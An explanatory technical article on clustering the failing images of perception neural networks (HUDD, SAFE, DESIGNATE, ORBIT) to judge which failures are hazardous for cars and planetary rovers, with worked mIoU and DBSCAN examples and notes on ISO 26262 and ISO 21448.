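# Clustering the failures of perception networks to decide which are acceptable from a hazard standpoint

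## What is being decided, and the terms needed to decide it

A deep neural network (DNN) is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers tuned on example data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Cars, drones, satellites and planetary rovers use DNNs to interpret camera images, for example to detect which way a driver is looking or to mark which parts of a landscape are rock and which are sand. Every such DNN gets some images wrong, and testing often finds hundreds or thousands of these errors, too many for engineers to study one at a time. The errors differ greatly in what they can cause. A rover takes an unnecessary detour if its DNN labels a patch of sand as rock, but it may hit a rock that the DNN labels as sand. Someone has to decide which kinds of error are tolerable and which need a remedy.

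Sorting the images into groups makes that decision manageable. In *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, Attaoui and Pastore (2025) recommend this to users of ORBIT, their method for generating images on which a DNN will probably fail. Engineers run a clustering algorithm to group similar images. They inspect a few images from each cluster (five, for example), work out by hand what the correct output would have been, and measure how far the DNN's output was from it. They then judge whether the errors are acceptable for each kind of situation they find. According to the paper, they can accept errors if the situation is unlikely to arise or if the errors cannot lead to a hazard. Its example of a harmless error is predicting a rock where there is only sand, which makes the rover take a slight detour.

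The paper gives this advice in one paragraph and does not test it in its experiments. Those experiments measure how well ORBIT finds failing images, how much a DNN improves after retraining on them, and how the choice of image generator affects both. No engineer in the experiments judged whether a failure was acceptable, so good results at finding failures are not evidence that people who follow the procedure judge those failures soundly.

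### From a wrong output to a hazard

The *ground truth* for an image is the correct output. For an image of Martian ground with a rock in it, this is a map that labels every pixel. A person can draw the map, or a simulator can supply it if the scene is simulated. The *prediction error* is the difference between the DNN's output and the ground truth, and it has a kind as well as a size. Knowing that six pixels of rock were labelled as sand is more useful to a safety engineer than knowing only that six pixels were wrong.

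A *failure* is an output whose prediction error exceeds a stated threshold, and the image that caused it is a *failing image*. When a DNN picks one of eight gaze directions, its answer is either right or wrong, so the threshold is obvious. When a DNN outputs an angle or a map of labels, someone has to choose the threshold. A stricter threshold yields more failures from the same DNN, so an auditor should ask early which one was used.

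A *failure scenario* is a kind of situation in which the DNN tends to fail, such as when a driver's face is turned so far that one eye is hidden. Clustering is meant to recover these scenarios from the failing images, so that engineers can judge a couple of dozen situations instead of many hundreds of images.

All of these terms describe the DNN, which is one component. A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a rover driving towards a rock it has not detected. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 defines *harm* as physical injury or damage to people's health, and the Korean glossary *ISO 26262 용어* reproduces the wording. There are no people near a Mars rover, so for a rover harm has to include damage to the vehicle or loss of the mission.

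Whether a failure becomes a hazard depends on everything that affects how the vehicle responds to the DNN's output, including its speed, planning software, other sensors and driver, if it has one. Missing a rock thirty metres ahead may not matter if the DNN labels it correctly in the next few images, but missing it at two metres probably does.

How often a failure occurs is separate from what it causes. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy et al., 2023) contrasts two systems inside a car. A DNN that checks seats for unattended children may mistake a bag in a child seat for a child. Objects in child seats might be very common, but the result is a false alarm, not a hazard. A DNN that misreads the driver's gaze may keep the car from detecting that the driver is not watching the road. Ranking failures by frequency alone could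 easily place the false alarm above the gaze error.

The clustering methods in the same paper apply to model-level testing, in which engineers test the DNN in isolation. The researchers left support for system-level testing, which runs the complete system, such as an autonomous car in a simulator, to future work. An engineer can therefore use a cluster to see where the DNN fails, but has to establish what the vehicle then does from other knowledge.

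### Scoring a map of labels

A DNN that labels every pixel can be partly right, so engineers need a score for how right it is. A common one is *mean intersection over union* (mIoU). For each class $c$, such as rock, the engineer counts the pixels that the DNN correctly gave that label (hits, $h_c$), the pixels that it wrongly gave that label (added, $a_c$), and the pixels of that class that it labelled as something else (missed, $m_c$). The overlap for a class is its hits divided by the sum of the three counts, and the score is the average overlap over all $C$ classes:

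$$\text{overlap}_c = \frac{h_c}{h_c+a_c+m_c}, \qquad \text{mIoU} = \frac{\text{overlap}_1+\dots+\text{overlap}_C}{C}$$

It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect map). Here are two made-up images of 100 pixels each, whose only classes are rock and sand. In one, the DNN misses most of a rock, and in the other it predicts rock where there is sand.

| | Missed rock | Phantom rock |
|---|---|---|
| True pixels, rock / sand | 10 / 90 | 4 / 96 |
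| Predicted pixels, rock / sand | 4 / 96 | 10 / 90 |
| Overlap for rock | 4 / (4 + 0 + 6) = 0.40 | 4 / (4 + 6 + 0) = 0.40 |
| Overlap for sand | 90 / (90 + 6 + 0) = 0.94 | 90 / (90 + 0 + 6) = 0.94 |
| mIoU | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| What the rover may do | drive into the rock | make a detour |

In both images the DNN labels 94 of the 100 pixels correctly, but the mIoU is only 0.67 because it gives the small class the same weight as the large one. Attaoui and Pastore value that property because soil covers most of a Martian landscape, and mistakes about soil matter less for safety than mistakes about rocks.

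The two columns also show that the score treats a wrongly added pixel and a wrongly missed pixel alike, so swapping the truth and the prediction doesn't change it. Attaoui and Pastore expect hazards to be more likely when predictions are particularly bad, and mention an mIoU below 0.10 as a possible danger zone. That tendency is plausible, but sorting failures by mIoU would rank the missed rock and the phantom rock equally, which is why the procedure has a person look at the images and name the type of error.

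### Why engineers must list the unsafe situations

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) define the relevant terms for cars. ISO 26262, whose current vocabulary is given in ISO (2018), covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken chip or a software fault. A DNN can mislabel a pedestrian even when the hardware is sound and the software correctly computes the function the network learned.

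ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", addresses that gap. It covers hazards that arise because a function that works as built is not good enough for the situation, and its introduction mentions machine learning. The key term is *triggering condition*, a specific condition that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In the standard's example, an automated emergency braking system on a highway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes, although no part of the car has broken. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

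ISO 21448 separates component from vehicle much as the definitions above do, but uses different terms. In the standard, a wrong output from one element is an "output insufficiency", which contributes to hazardous vehicle behaviour either alone or together with insufficiencies elsewhere. A "scenario" is a sequence of scenes over time. A cluster of still photographs has no such sequence, so what this line of research calls a failure scenario is closer to the standard's "triggering condition".

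ISO 21448 applies to series-production road vehicles, so for a rover or an aircraft it can serve only as a template. ISO marked it for revision in October 2025 and closed comments on a working draft of the next ISO 26262 vocabulary in March 2026.

*Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair* (Fahmy, 2023) lists three tasks that the standards require of engineers: identifying the situations in which the system may be unsafe, finding countermeasures, and demonstrating that unsafe conditions are unlikely. For ordinary software, engineers can inspect the code, where the decisions are written. A DNN computes its decisions through many layers of arithmetic, so reading the program does not reveal that it will fail on, for example, a turned head. Engineers can instead look through all the failing images for common features, but Fahmy notes that this is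 laborious and error-prone with large test sets. Clustering is meant to group the images automatically.

Setting a high accuracy target does not let engineers skip the list. The 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 allowed quantitative targets, but according to *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020), it also warned that such targets are not sufficient and that engineers remain liable for hazardous scenarios missing from the test set.

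Their own example is a scenario that appears in the test set, but only rarely. IEE, a maker of in-car sensors, was developing a DNN to detect gaze direction, and the researchers generated eye images for it with a simulator. The simulator varied the head angle between 160 degrees (turned right) and 220 degrees (turned left), so very few images showed a head at either extreme. At those extremes one eye is barely visible and the prediction may be inaccurate, but average accuracy over the whole test set could still look excellent.

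A DNN's average accuracy can be high even if it always fails in one situation. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test images show a head turned that far, and the DNN gets all 20 wrong and everything else right. Its accuracy is 98 per cent, but it fails every time a driver turns that far, which on a real road may be many times a day.

The example also matters when rarity is the ground for accepting a failure. A scenario can be rare in the test set but common in use, because its share of the test set depends on how the images were collected. ORBIT widens this gap because it searches for diverse images likely to cause failures, so the size of a cluster of these images doesn't indicate how often a rover will meet the situation. Even rarity in use is not always enough to make a failure acceptable, because ISO defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

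### The research behind the procedure, and an invented case

Most of the work on the clustering steps comes from one group at the University of Luxembourg, much of it with IEE as industrial partner. HUDD (2020) groups failing images by which parts of the DNN mattered most to its output. SAFE (2022) groups them by visual similarity, without needing access to the DNN's internals. In 2023 Attaoui and colleagues compared 99 variants of these methods on six DNNs, using failures whose causes they had deliberately introduced. With the best variants, an average of 94.3 per cent of the images in a cluster shared one cause. ORBIT followed in 2025, with a DNN for Martian terrain developed in a project with the European Space Agency. It refers anyone doing safety analysis to the earlier clustering methods. The clustering has been tested several times, though rarely by outsiders, while the final judgement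 about hazards has no comparable record of tests.

Clustering can greatly reduce the number of images a person has to inspect. In the HUDD experiments, Fahmy and colleagues grouped between 506 and 5,371 failing images per DNN into 11 to 20 clusters. Inspecting five images per cluster would mean looking at 55 to 100 images per DNN.

An invented example illustrates the steps. A Mars rover carries a DNN that labels each pixel of a camera image as soil, sand, rock or bedrock. Its engineers have collected 800 *suspected failures*, which are images on which the DNN probably failed, as flagged by a method that doesn't use ground truth. A clustering algorithm sorts them into 25 clusters of 32 images. The engineers inspect and hand-label five images from each cluster, 125 in all.

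The invented case uses round but plausible numbers. Attaoui and Pastore report between 649 and 865 generated images for each variant of ORBIT, and they obtained between 26 and 123 clusters when they clustered pooled images to compare two image generators. Real clusters vary in size, and some algorithms leave some images unclustered. The invented case ignores both complications to keep the arithmetic easy.

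In this invented case, the engineers do not examine 675 of the 800 images. Suppose one cluster holds rippled sand that the DNN labels as rock, and another holds small rocks in shadow that it labels as sand. The engineers might accept the errors on rippled sand and reject those on shadowed rocks. In each cluster, they would be applying a judgment based on five images to 27 others that nobody has looked at, some of which may show a different error or no failure at all.

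## Collecting the failing images, with and without ground truth

Before clustering, engineers decide which DNN outputs count as failures and which images to run through the DNN. Both choices limit which failure scenarios can appear in the clusters.

### Where to set the threshold

Researchers have used fixed limits for DNNs that output positions or angles. Fahmy and colleagues set one for a DNN that locates 27 landmarks on a face, and Attaoui and colleagues set the other two in the table when they compared clustering methods.

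| Output of the DNN | It counts as a failure if | Failing images in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Face landmarks | the landmarks are more than 4 pixels off on average | 1,554 of 2,825 |
| Steering angle | the angle is more than 0.18 radian (10.3 degrees) off | 7,169 of 45,406 |
| Car positions | at least one predicted car is more than 10 pixels off | 444 of 4,996 |

These limits miss some errors that matter for safety. The landmark limit applies to the average error, so an output with 26 exact landmarks and one that is 100 pixels off passes, because its average error is only 3.7 pixels. The car limit applies only to cars that the DNN has detected, because a missed car has no predicted position to measure. Missing a car is probably the more dangerous error.

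The paper gives the steering limit as a squared error of 0.18 radian, but a squared angle is not in radians. It also gives the limit as 10.3 degrees, which matches an unsquared error of 0.18 radian. A squared error of 0.18 would allow about 24 degrees, so an auditor should check which version the code applies. The researchers took the 10.3-degree limit from earlier work on DNN testing, not from an analysis of what the car would do. An error of that size may be harmless in a car park but dangerous on a motorway.

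Attaoui and Pastore set no failure threshold for their Mars DNN. They report the spread of mIoU scores instead, which makes it possible to work out what different thresholds would do. The most effective version of ORBIT generated 740 images:

| Failure if mIoU is below | Share of the images | Images to cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 5% | 37 |
| 0.29 | 25% | 185 |
| 0.44 | 50% | 370 |
| 0.63 | 75% | 555 |

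Raising the threshold from 0.08 to 0.63 multiplies the number of images by fifteen. Many of the added images will have mild errors, such as a slightly misplaced edge between soil and sand, and these can form their own clusters or blur the clusters of serious errors. But a low threshold can remove a whole scenario whose errors are dangerous but cover a small area.

An image can pass a demanding mIoU threshold even if the DNN missed every rock in it. If the overlap is 0.95 for soil, sand and bedrock and 0 for rock, the mIoU is 0.71. One remedy is to set a threshold for the class that matters most. In *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) did something similar for city streets by scoring the DNN only on its overlap for cars.

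### Where the images come from

The simplest source is a labelled test set, on which engineers run the DNN and keep the failing images. If the labels are right, every image they keep is a confirmed failure. But they can find failures only in scenarios that somebody put into the set. Fahmy and colleagues generated their face images from computer models of heads, which are expensive to make, and used six heads for training and one for testing. All 1,554 landmark failures come from that one test head, so no clustering method could reveal from them that the DNN does worse on a different face shape.

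Images from the field show the conditions the DNN will operate in, and in roughly the right proportions if nobody selects them. But they come without ground truth, and for a planetary rover they are extremely expensive to collect. The main public source for Mars is AI4MARS, a set of real images for which people drew the label maps. Attaoui and Pastore used 16,064 of these images to train their DNN and 966 to test it.

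Simulators can supply as many images as engineers want, but the images often look artificial, and many simulators cannot supply the right kind of ground truth. The European Space Agency and many space companies use PANGU, a simulator that renders detailed planetary surfaces but does not output a map of which pixels are rock. Researchers have tackled the artificial look with *generative adversarial networks* (GANs). A GAN has one network that generates images and another that tries to tell them from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generated images more realistic.

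### DESIGNATE: searching with ground truth

DESIGNATE, the method in the 2024 paper and the predecessor of ORBIT, combines a search algorithm, a GAN and a simulator, which must output ground truth. The search varies simulator settings such as the camera's position and orientation. For each combination of settings, the simulator outputs a label map, the GAN (Pix2PixHD) turns the map into a realistic image, and the DNN under test labels the image.

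The program then computes two numbers and tries to make both small. One is the DNN's accuracy, which for Mars is the mIoU. The other is the picture's similarity to the pictures already in an archive:

$$F_{\text{similarity}}(I) = \frac{1}{1+d(I)}$$

Here $d(I)$ is the distance from picture $I$ to the closest picture in the archive. The program computes it from *feature vectors*, lists of numbers that a separate network derives from each picture and that are close together for pictures with similar contents. If $d(I)$ is below a minimum distance, the program assigns a score of 2, which is worse than any genuine score. A genetic algorithm keeps the settings with the best scores, recombines and alters them, and repeats. In the experiments it ran for 100 generations of 12 settings each.

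An image enters the archive if it is at least the minimum distance from every image already there. If it is closer, it can only replace its nearest neighbour, and only if the DNN does worse on it than on that neighbour. The archive therefore fills with images that differ from each other and on which the DNN does badly.

The program also gives a score of 2 to pictures that make the DNN fail for uninteresting reasons. On Mars, these are pictures that are at least 70 per cent sky. On city streets, they include pictures with no cars and pictures in which cars fill 40 per cent or more of the view. The street version also filters out pictures that do not match their label map. It discards a picture if the DNN's car overlap is more than 0.1 higher on the simulator's raw image than on the GAN's version, since that often means the GAN has left out a car. The researchers did not use this filter for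 Mars, so if the GAN leaves out a small rock, the DNN's score drops because it did not detect that rock.

In at least a quarter of DESIGNATE's city-street pictures, the DNN labeled no car pixels correctly. The median car overlap was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for pictures from randomly chosen settings.

Lower scores do not always mean better tests, though. In the Mars tests, a version of DESIGNATE without the GAN had the lowest median mIoU, 0.32, which Attaoui and colleagues attribute to crude simulator images that the DNN would never receive in use. They also tested TACTIC, a method that changes the weather in street photographs. Its rainy scenes had a median car overlap of 0.10, but no cars were visible in them.

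### ORBIT: four signals in place of ground truth

ORBIT keeps DESIGNATE's search, archive and similarity score, but replaces the two steps that need a label map. It uses a different GAN, CycleGAN, to convert the simulator's picture directly into a realistic one, and it replaces accuracy with one of four signals that the DNN may be wrong. In the formulas below, $P(I)$ is the DNN's output for picture $I$.

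**Disagreement after flipping.** The program mirrors the picture from left to right and runs the DNN on both versions. It then mirrors the output for the original, so that the two label maps should be identical, and computes their overlap:

$$F_{\text{flip}}(I) = \text{mIoU}\big(\text{mirror}(P(I)),\; P(I_{\text{flip}})\big)$$

Suppose the DNN labels 10 of 100 pixels as rock in the original image but only 4 of those 10 in the mirrored copy. It labels all other pixels in both images as sand. The score is 0.67, the same as for the missed rock and the phantom rock earlier. We can tell from the score that the outputs conflict, but not which is closer to the truth.

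**Disagreement after added noise.** The program adds random noise to the picture and compares the outputs with and without it:

$$F_{\text{noise}}(I) = \text{mIoU}\big(P(I),\; P(I_{\text{noise}})\big)$$

For a DNN that outputs a number, such as a steering angle, Attaoui and Pastore suggest $1/(|P(I)-P(I_{\text{noise}})|+1)$, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the difference between the two outputs grows.

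Flipping and noise are useful signals only if the DNN normally handles mirrored and noisy images well. The Mars DNN had not learned to do so, so the researchers computed each signal with a copy trained for 20 more epochs (passes through the training data) on data in which half the images were mirrored or noisy. An image can therefore enter the archive because the copy is inconsistent, even if the DNN that will go into the rover is consistent.

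**Distance from the training activations.** DNN's *activations* are the values that its artificial neurons compute for a picture. Unusual activations suggest that the training data contained nothing similar. Attaoui and Pastore use a measure called distance-based surprise adequacy, which they describe as the distance between a picture's activations $A(I)$ and those of the closest training picture:

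$$\text{DSA}(I) = \min_{J \in \text{training set}} \lVert A(I) - A(J) \rVert$$

**Variance with dropout.** *Dropout* switches off a random selection of neurons. The program runs the DNN $M$ times on the same picture with different neurons switched off, and averages the variance of the output over all pixels $p$:

$$F_{\text{MCD}}(I) = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{p \in I} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(P_m(p)-\bar{P}(p)\big)^2$$

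$P_m(p)$ is the output for pixel $p$ in run $m$, $\bar{P}(p)$ is its mean over the runs, and $|I|$ is the number of pixels. The experiments used $M = 5$.

Implementing the last two signals as printed would send the search in the wrong direction. The search minimises its scores, but both formulas grow as the DNN becomes less sure, so the search would favour pictures that the DNN finds familiar and labels consistently. Attaoui and Pastore interpret a lower dropout score as a sign of greater uncertainty, so their program probably reverses the formula somewhere. An auditor can check this in their published code and data.

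### The Mars experiment

Attaoui and Pastore compared the four signals with DESIGNATE and with randomly chosen settings. They had trained the DNN, a widely used pixel-labelling network called DeepLabV3, on AI4MARS for 100 epochs. They ran each method ten times in their own Mars simulator, which does output label maps. ORBIT's search did not use these maps to judge the DNN, but the researchers used them afterwards to compute the true mIoU of every picture.

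| Method | Images | 5th percentile | First quartile | Median mIoU | Third quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORBIT, flipping | 740 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ORBIT, noise | 865 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| ORBIT, activation distance | 649 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| ORBIT, dropout | 791 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| DESIGNATE | 764 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Random settings | 1,031 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

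Flipping, noise and activation distance did about as well as DESIGNATE, although DESIGNATE's search used the true accuracy. A picture drawn at random from the flipping archive has only a 31 per cent chance of having a higher mIoU than one drawn from the random set. For dropout the chance is 47 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected if dropout made no difference. The paper nevertheless concludes that all four signals beat random settings significantly. With the pictures from ten runs pooled, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the difference is the better guide here, and by that measure dropout barely helped.

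The pictures from the search also varied much more than the random ones. The median distance from a picture to its closest neighbour was 12.87 to 13.37 for the four signals and 5.88 for random settings.

On the 966 labelled real images in the AI4MARS test set, the DNN's median mIoU was 0.44, the same as on the pictures from flipping. The comparison is loose, because people labelled the real images and a simulator labelled the others. Still, if a team already has a labelled set of real images, a search may not find worse failures than that set contains. A search is useful because it can cover scenes that nobody has photographed.

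Attaoui and Pastore offer a hypothesis for why flipping did best, though they did not test it separately. If mirroring should change nothing, two outputs that disagree about a pixel cannot both be right, so if they disagree on 30 per cent of the pixels, at least one of them is wrong on at least 15 per cent. Variance under dropout does not guarantee an error, since a DNN's outputs can vary even when its answer is right. Noise may amplify mistakes already present in a weaker form, and unusual activations point to unfamiliar scenes, on which the DNN may or may not fail.

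Flipping images does not reveal consistent errors. If the DNN labels every shadowed rock as sand, it will do so in the mirrored copy too, and the two maps will agree. Such errors are especially dangerous because the rover cannot count on the next few images to correct them.

### Suspected failures and confirmed failures

Some of the suspected failures in an ORBIT archive are not failures. A quarter of the pictures from flipping had an mIoU of 0.63 or more, and a quarter of those from dropout had 0.74 or more. If the 800 pictures in the invented rover case resembled the flipping archive and the engineers set their threshold at 0.63, about 200 of the pictures would not be failures. If these were spread evenly, each cluster of 32 pictures would contain eight of them, and a sample of five would include one or two.

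The true share could be higher or lower in practice, because the experiment was easier than the situation ORBIT is meant for. To compare the search methods fairly, Attaoui and Pastore made all the pictures in the table with Pix2PixHD, which works from label maps. With CycleGAN, they could not compute the mIoU, because a CycleGAN picture may not match the simulator's map. They compared the signals instead and found almost the same median for flipping (0.47, against 0.48 with Pix2PixHD). This similarity is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many of the failures were real.

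The word "failure" is also ambiguous in the wider DNN testing literature. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) counts a failure whenever the DNN's prediction for an altered image differs from its prediction for the original, so a wrong prediction that stays the same is not a failure. Anyone who reuses another team's set of failures should check whether that team compared the outputs with ground truth.

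Many newer test generators use *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image. They can generate convincing scenes without a simulator, but they do not supply a label map. Researchers often assume that the image shows what they asked for, and count a failure if the DNN's output does not match the request.

Generated pictures often don't show what they were meant to show, so a misclassification may not be a real failure. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) compared diffusion models with GANs and an older type of generator. Two people assessed each picture that a DNN misclassified. When the diffusion model made small changes to pictures of pizza, 65 of the 71 apparent failures still showed a pizza. When it made large changes to pictures of house numbers, only 4 of the 95 apparent failures were recognisable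 digits with the intended value. The other 91 were faulty, showed a different digit, or left the two assessors in disagreement about whether they were valid.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, a method that starts with a generated picture and adjusts the diffusion model until the DNN makes a chosen error, while keeping the picture close to the original. Twenty people judged that the intended object was still present in 79 per cent of HyNeA's pictures, against 46 and 29 per cent for two other methods. Their judgements did not agree very closely, and they saw only everyday objects and animals. HyNeA also made an object detector fail on all 50 generated driving scenes, but nobody checked whether the objects were still there, so these remain suspected failures.

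Another approach is to alter only the parts of an image that should not affect the right answer. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) restyles pictures from a driving simulator, for instance as autumn or a dust storm, but keeps the road the same. The correct steering does not change, so the simulator's ground truth still applies. The researchers left out changes such as snow, which might require different steering on the same road. An automatic filter compares the shape of the road before and after, and human judges largely agreed with it. They considered 3 of the 51 pictures it accepted invalid, and 16 of the 36 it rejected valid. The paper reports the rate of wrongly accepted pictures as 3 per cent, which is their share of all 87 pictures. They make up 6 per cent of the accepted pictures, which are the ones engineers would use.

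### Why the counts are not frequencies

Even if every failure in an archive were confirmed, the archive would not be a representative sample of what the vehicle will encounter. DESIGNATE and ORBIT use the same rule for admitting images. Under that rule, a thousand nearly identical views of rippled sand may leave one image in the archive, while a rare type of rock that looks different from every angle may leave thirty.

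Attaoui and Pastore clustered the pooled pictures from the two GANs and concluded that both had covered the same kinds of scene. With flipping as the signal, however, the number of pictures per cluster differed significantly between the GANs. The simulated Mars was the same for both, so the difference came from the tools.

Choosing settings at random does not solve the problem, because the images still come from the simulator's landscape rather than the rover's route. In the invented case, the two clusters are the same size, but the rover might meet the rippled sand every hour and the shadowed rocks once a year, or the other way round. To find out which, the engineers need evidence from outside the archive, such as field images or the planned route.

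## Grouping the images by similarity

A clustering algorithm compares numbers, so engineers must first choose how to represent each failing image as a feature vector. They also choose whether to shorten that vector and which algorithm forms the groups. Researchers call the groups *root-cause clusters* because they hope the images in each one share a failure scenario.

HUDD and SAFE, the two methods from Luxembourg, differ in all three choices.

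### HUDD: what the DNN relied on

HUDD represents an image by a *heatmap*, which gives every neuron in one layer of the DNN a relevance score. The score measures how much the neuron contributed to the output. Fahmy and colleagues compute it with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which starts from the DNN's score for the class it chose and shares that score out backwards, layer by layer. Neuron $i$ receives a share of the relevance $R_l$ of every neuron $l$ in the next layer:

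$$R_i = \sum_l \frac{z_{il}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'l}}\,R_l, \qquad z_{il} = a_i\,w_{il}^{+}$$

The second formula applies to linear layers. Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $w_{il}^{+}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $l$, with negative weights set to zero. If neuron $l$ has a relevance of 6 and receives contributions of 2 and 1 from two neurons, those neurons get 4 and 2 of its relevance.

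The size of the scores varies from layer to layer, so the program rescales them. For each layer $L$, it finds the smallest and largest score in the heatmaps of all failing images, and maps every score $H$ to a value between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde H = \frac{H - \min_L}{\max_L - \min_L}$$

The distance between images $a$ and $b$ is then the Euclidean distance between their rescaled heatmaps, summed over all entries $(i,j)$:

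$$d_L(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(\tilde H_a[i,j]-\tilde H_b[i,j]\big)^2}$$

HUDD passes these distances to *hierarchical agglomerative clustering*, which starts with each image in its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time. HUDD uses *Ward linkage*, which at each step picks the merger that adds least to the variance within clusters. The mergers form a tree, which HUDD can cut at any number of clusters.

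To decide where to cut, the program first averages the distances over all $N_j$ pairs of images in each cluster $C_j$. It then combines these averages into a score for the whole layer, the *weighted average intra-cluster distance* (WICD):

$$\text{ICD}(C_j) = \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{(a,b)\in C_j} d_L(a,b), \qquad \text{WICD}(L) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\text{ICD}(C_j)\,\frac{|C_j|}{n}$$

$K$ is the number of clusters and $n$ the number of images. A low WICD means that images in the same cluster have similar heatmaps. WICD tends to fall as the number of clusters grows, so minimising it would produce many tiny clusters. The program therefore chooses the number of clusters at the *knee point* of the curve, beyond which adding clusters reduces WICD only slightly. It does this for every layer and keeps the clusters from the layer with the lowest WICD.

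Two properties of these formulas can determine which layer is chosen, regardless of how good its clusters are. The size weights $|C_j|/n$ already add up to 1, so the extra division by $K$ favors layers with many clusters. If all clusters are equally tight, a layer with 20 clusters scores half as much as a layer with 10. Euclidean distance also grows with the number of heatmap entries. In AlexNet, the classifier used in most of the HUDD experiments, each heatmap has 43,264 entries in the eighth layer and 4,096 in the tenth. For the same typical difference per entry, images are 3.25 times as far apart in the eighth layer. An auditor can check whether these properties affect the result by comparing the chosen clusters with those from the second-best layer.

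Heatmaps can point to causes that nobody thought of. Fahmy and colleagues found two clusters of failures by a head-pose DNN in which the faces had visible white teeth. No teeth were visible in the training images, and the researchers suspect that the teeth caused the failures because they stand out in grey pictures.

HUDD also has to start from a particular output. In a classifier, this is the score of the chosen class. For the DNN that locates face landmarks, Fahmy and colleagues started from the landmark with the largest error, which they could identify only because they had ground truth. A DNN that labels every pixel has outputs for each pixel, so a rover team would first have to choose which pixels to explain. Without ground truth, the team would not know which pixels were mislabeled.

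### SAFE: what the images look like

Many companies buy DNNs that they cannot modify, and adding relevance propagation to a DNN is difficult even for those who can. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction*, therefore developed SAFE, which needs only the failing images. It works in four steps:

1. The program converts each image to 224 × 224 pixels.
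2. VGG-16, a separate network that learned to classify photographs from the public ImageNet collection, turns the image into 512 numbers.
3. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) reduces these to 256. It finds the directions in which the vectors vary most and keeps only each image's position along them.
4. DBSCAN, a density-based clustering algorithm, groups the shortened vectors.

Anyone who rebuilds SAFE from the publications has to resolve some contradictions. The SAFE paper names NumPy's reshape function as the tool for shrinking images from 640 × 480 pixels, but that function rearranges values and cannot reduce their number. The paper also describes PCA as reducing 512 numbers to 256, while the 2023 comparison by Attaoui and colleagues describes the same step as reducing 2,048 to 100.

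The SAFE researchers tried powers of two from 2 to 256, and 256 gave the best clusters. Since that was the largest value they tried, keeping more than 256 numbers might have worked even better.

DBSCAN treats crowded regions of the feature space as clusters. It has two settings, a distance threshold $\varepsilon$ and a minimum number of points, MinPts. With them, it sorts the images into three types:

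- A *core point* has at least MinPts points within distance $\varepsilon$.
- A *border point* has fewer, but lies within $\varepsilon$ of a core point.
- A *noise point* is neither, and belongs to no cluster.

Core points within $\varepsilon$ of each other belong to the same cluster, and border points join the cluster of a nearby core point.

SAFE sets $\varepsilon$ with the *elbow method*. The program computes the distance from every image to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances from small to large, and takes the value at which the curve turns sharply upwards. It then runs DBSCAN with different values of MinPts and keeps the result with the highest *Silhouette index*. For an image $i$, let $a(i)$ be the average distance to the other images in its cluster, and $b(i)$ the average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. The index is

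$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\big(a(i),\,b(i)\big)}$$

The silhouette index approaches 1 for an image deep inside a well-separated cluster and is negative for one closer to another cluster. The SAFE paper misprints the denominator as $\max(b(i)-a(i))$, which would equal the numerator and make the index useless.

On 1,580 failing images from the head-pose DNN, this procedure gave a threshold of 0.9, a MinPts of 9 and 20 clusters.

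### DBSCAN on eight points

Real feature vectors have hundreds of entries, but the algorithm works the same way with two. This example uses eight images with the feature vectors below, a threshold of 1.1 and a MinPts of 3. The MinPts count includes the point itself, as in scikit-learn, the software library that SAFE uses.

| Point | Points within 1.1 | Count | Type | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
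| (0,0) | itself, (0,1), (1,0) | 3 | core | A |
| (0,1) | itself, (0,0) | 2 | border | A |
| (1,0) | itself, (0,0), (2,0) | 3 | core | A |
| (2,0) | itself, (1,0) | 2 | border | A |
| (6,6) | itself, (6,7), (7,6) | 3 | core | B |
| (6,7) | itself, (6,6) | 2 | border | B |
| (7,6) | itself, (6,6) | 2 | border | B |
| (12,0) | itself | 1 | noise | none |

The points (0,0) and (2,0) are 2 apart, more than the threshold, but they belong to the same cluster because (1,0) links them. The elbow method would give almost the same threshold. Seven of the points have a neighbour at distance 1, while the nearest neighbour of (12,0) is 7.8 away, so the curve turns upwards right after 1.

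The point (2,0) has an average distance of 1.75 to the rest of cluster A and 7.69 to cluster B, so its Silhouette index is (7.69 − 1.75) / 7.69 = 0.77. The noise point has no index because it belongs to no cluster. An auditor should check how the program treats noise points when it averages the index. If it leaves them out, a setting can score well by discarding images that are hard to group.

The noise point could be the only image of a rare hazard. If engineers inspect images only from clusters, they will never see it. Raising the threshold does not help here, because clusters A and B merge at 7.2, before (12,0) joins anything at 7.8. Lowering MinPts to 1 would make the point its own cluster, but would do the same to every other isolated image. The simplest safeguard is to save the noise points as a separate group and inspect some or all of them.

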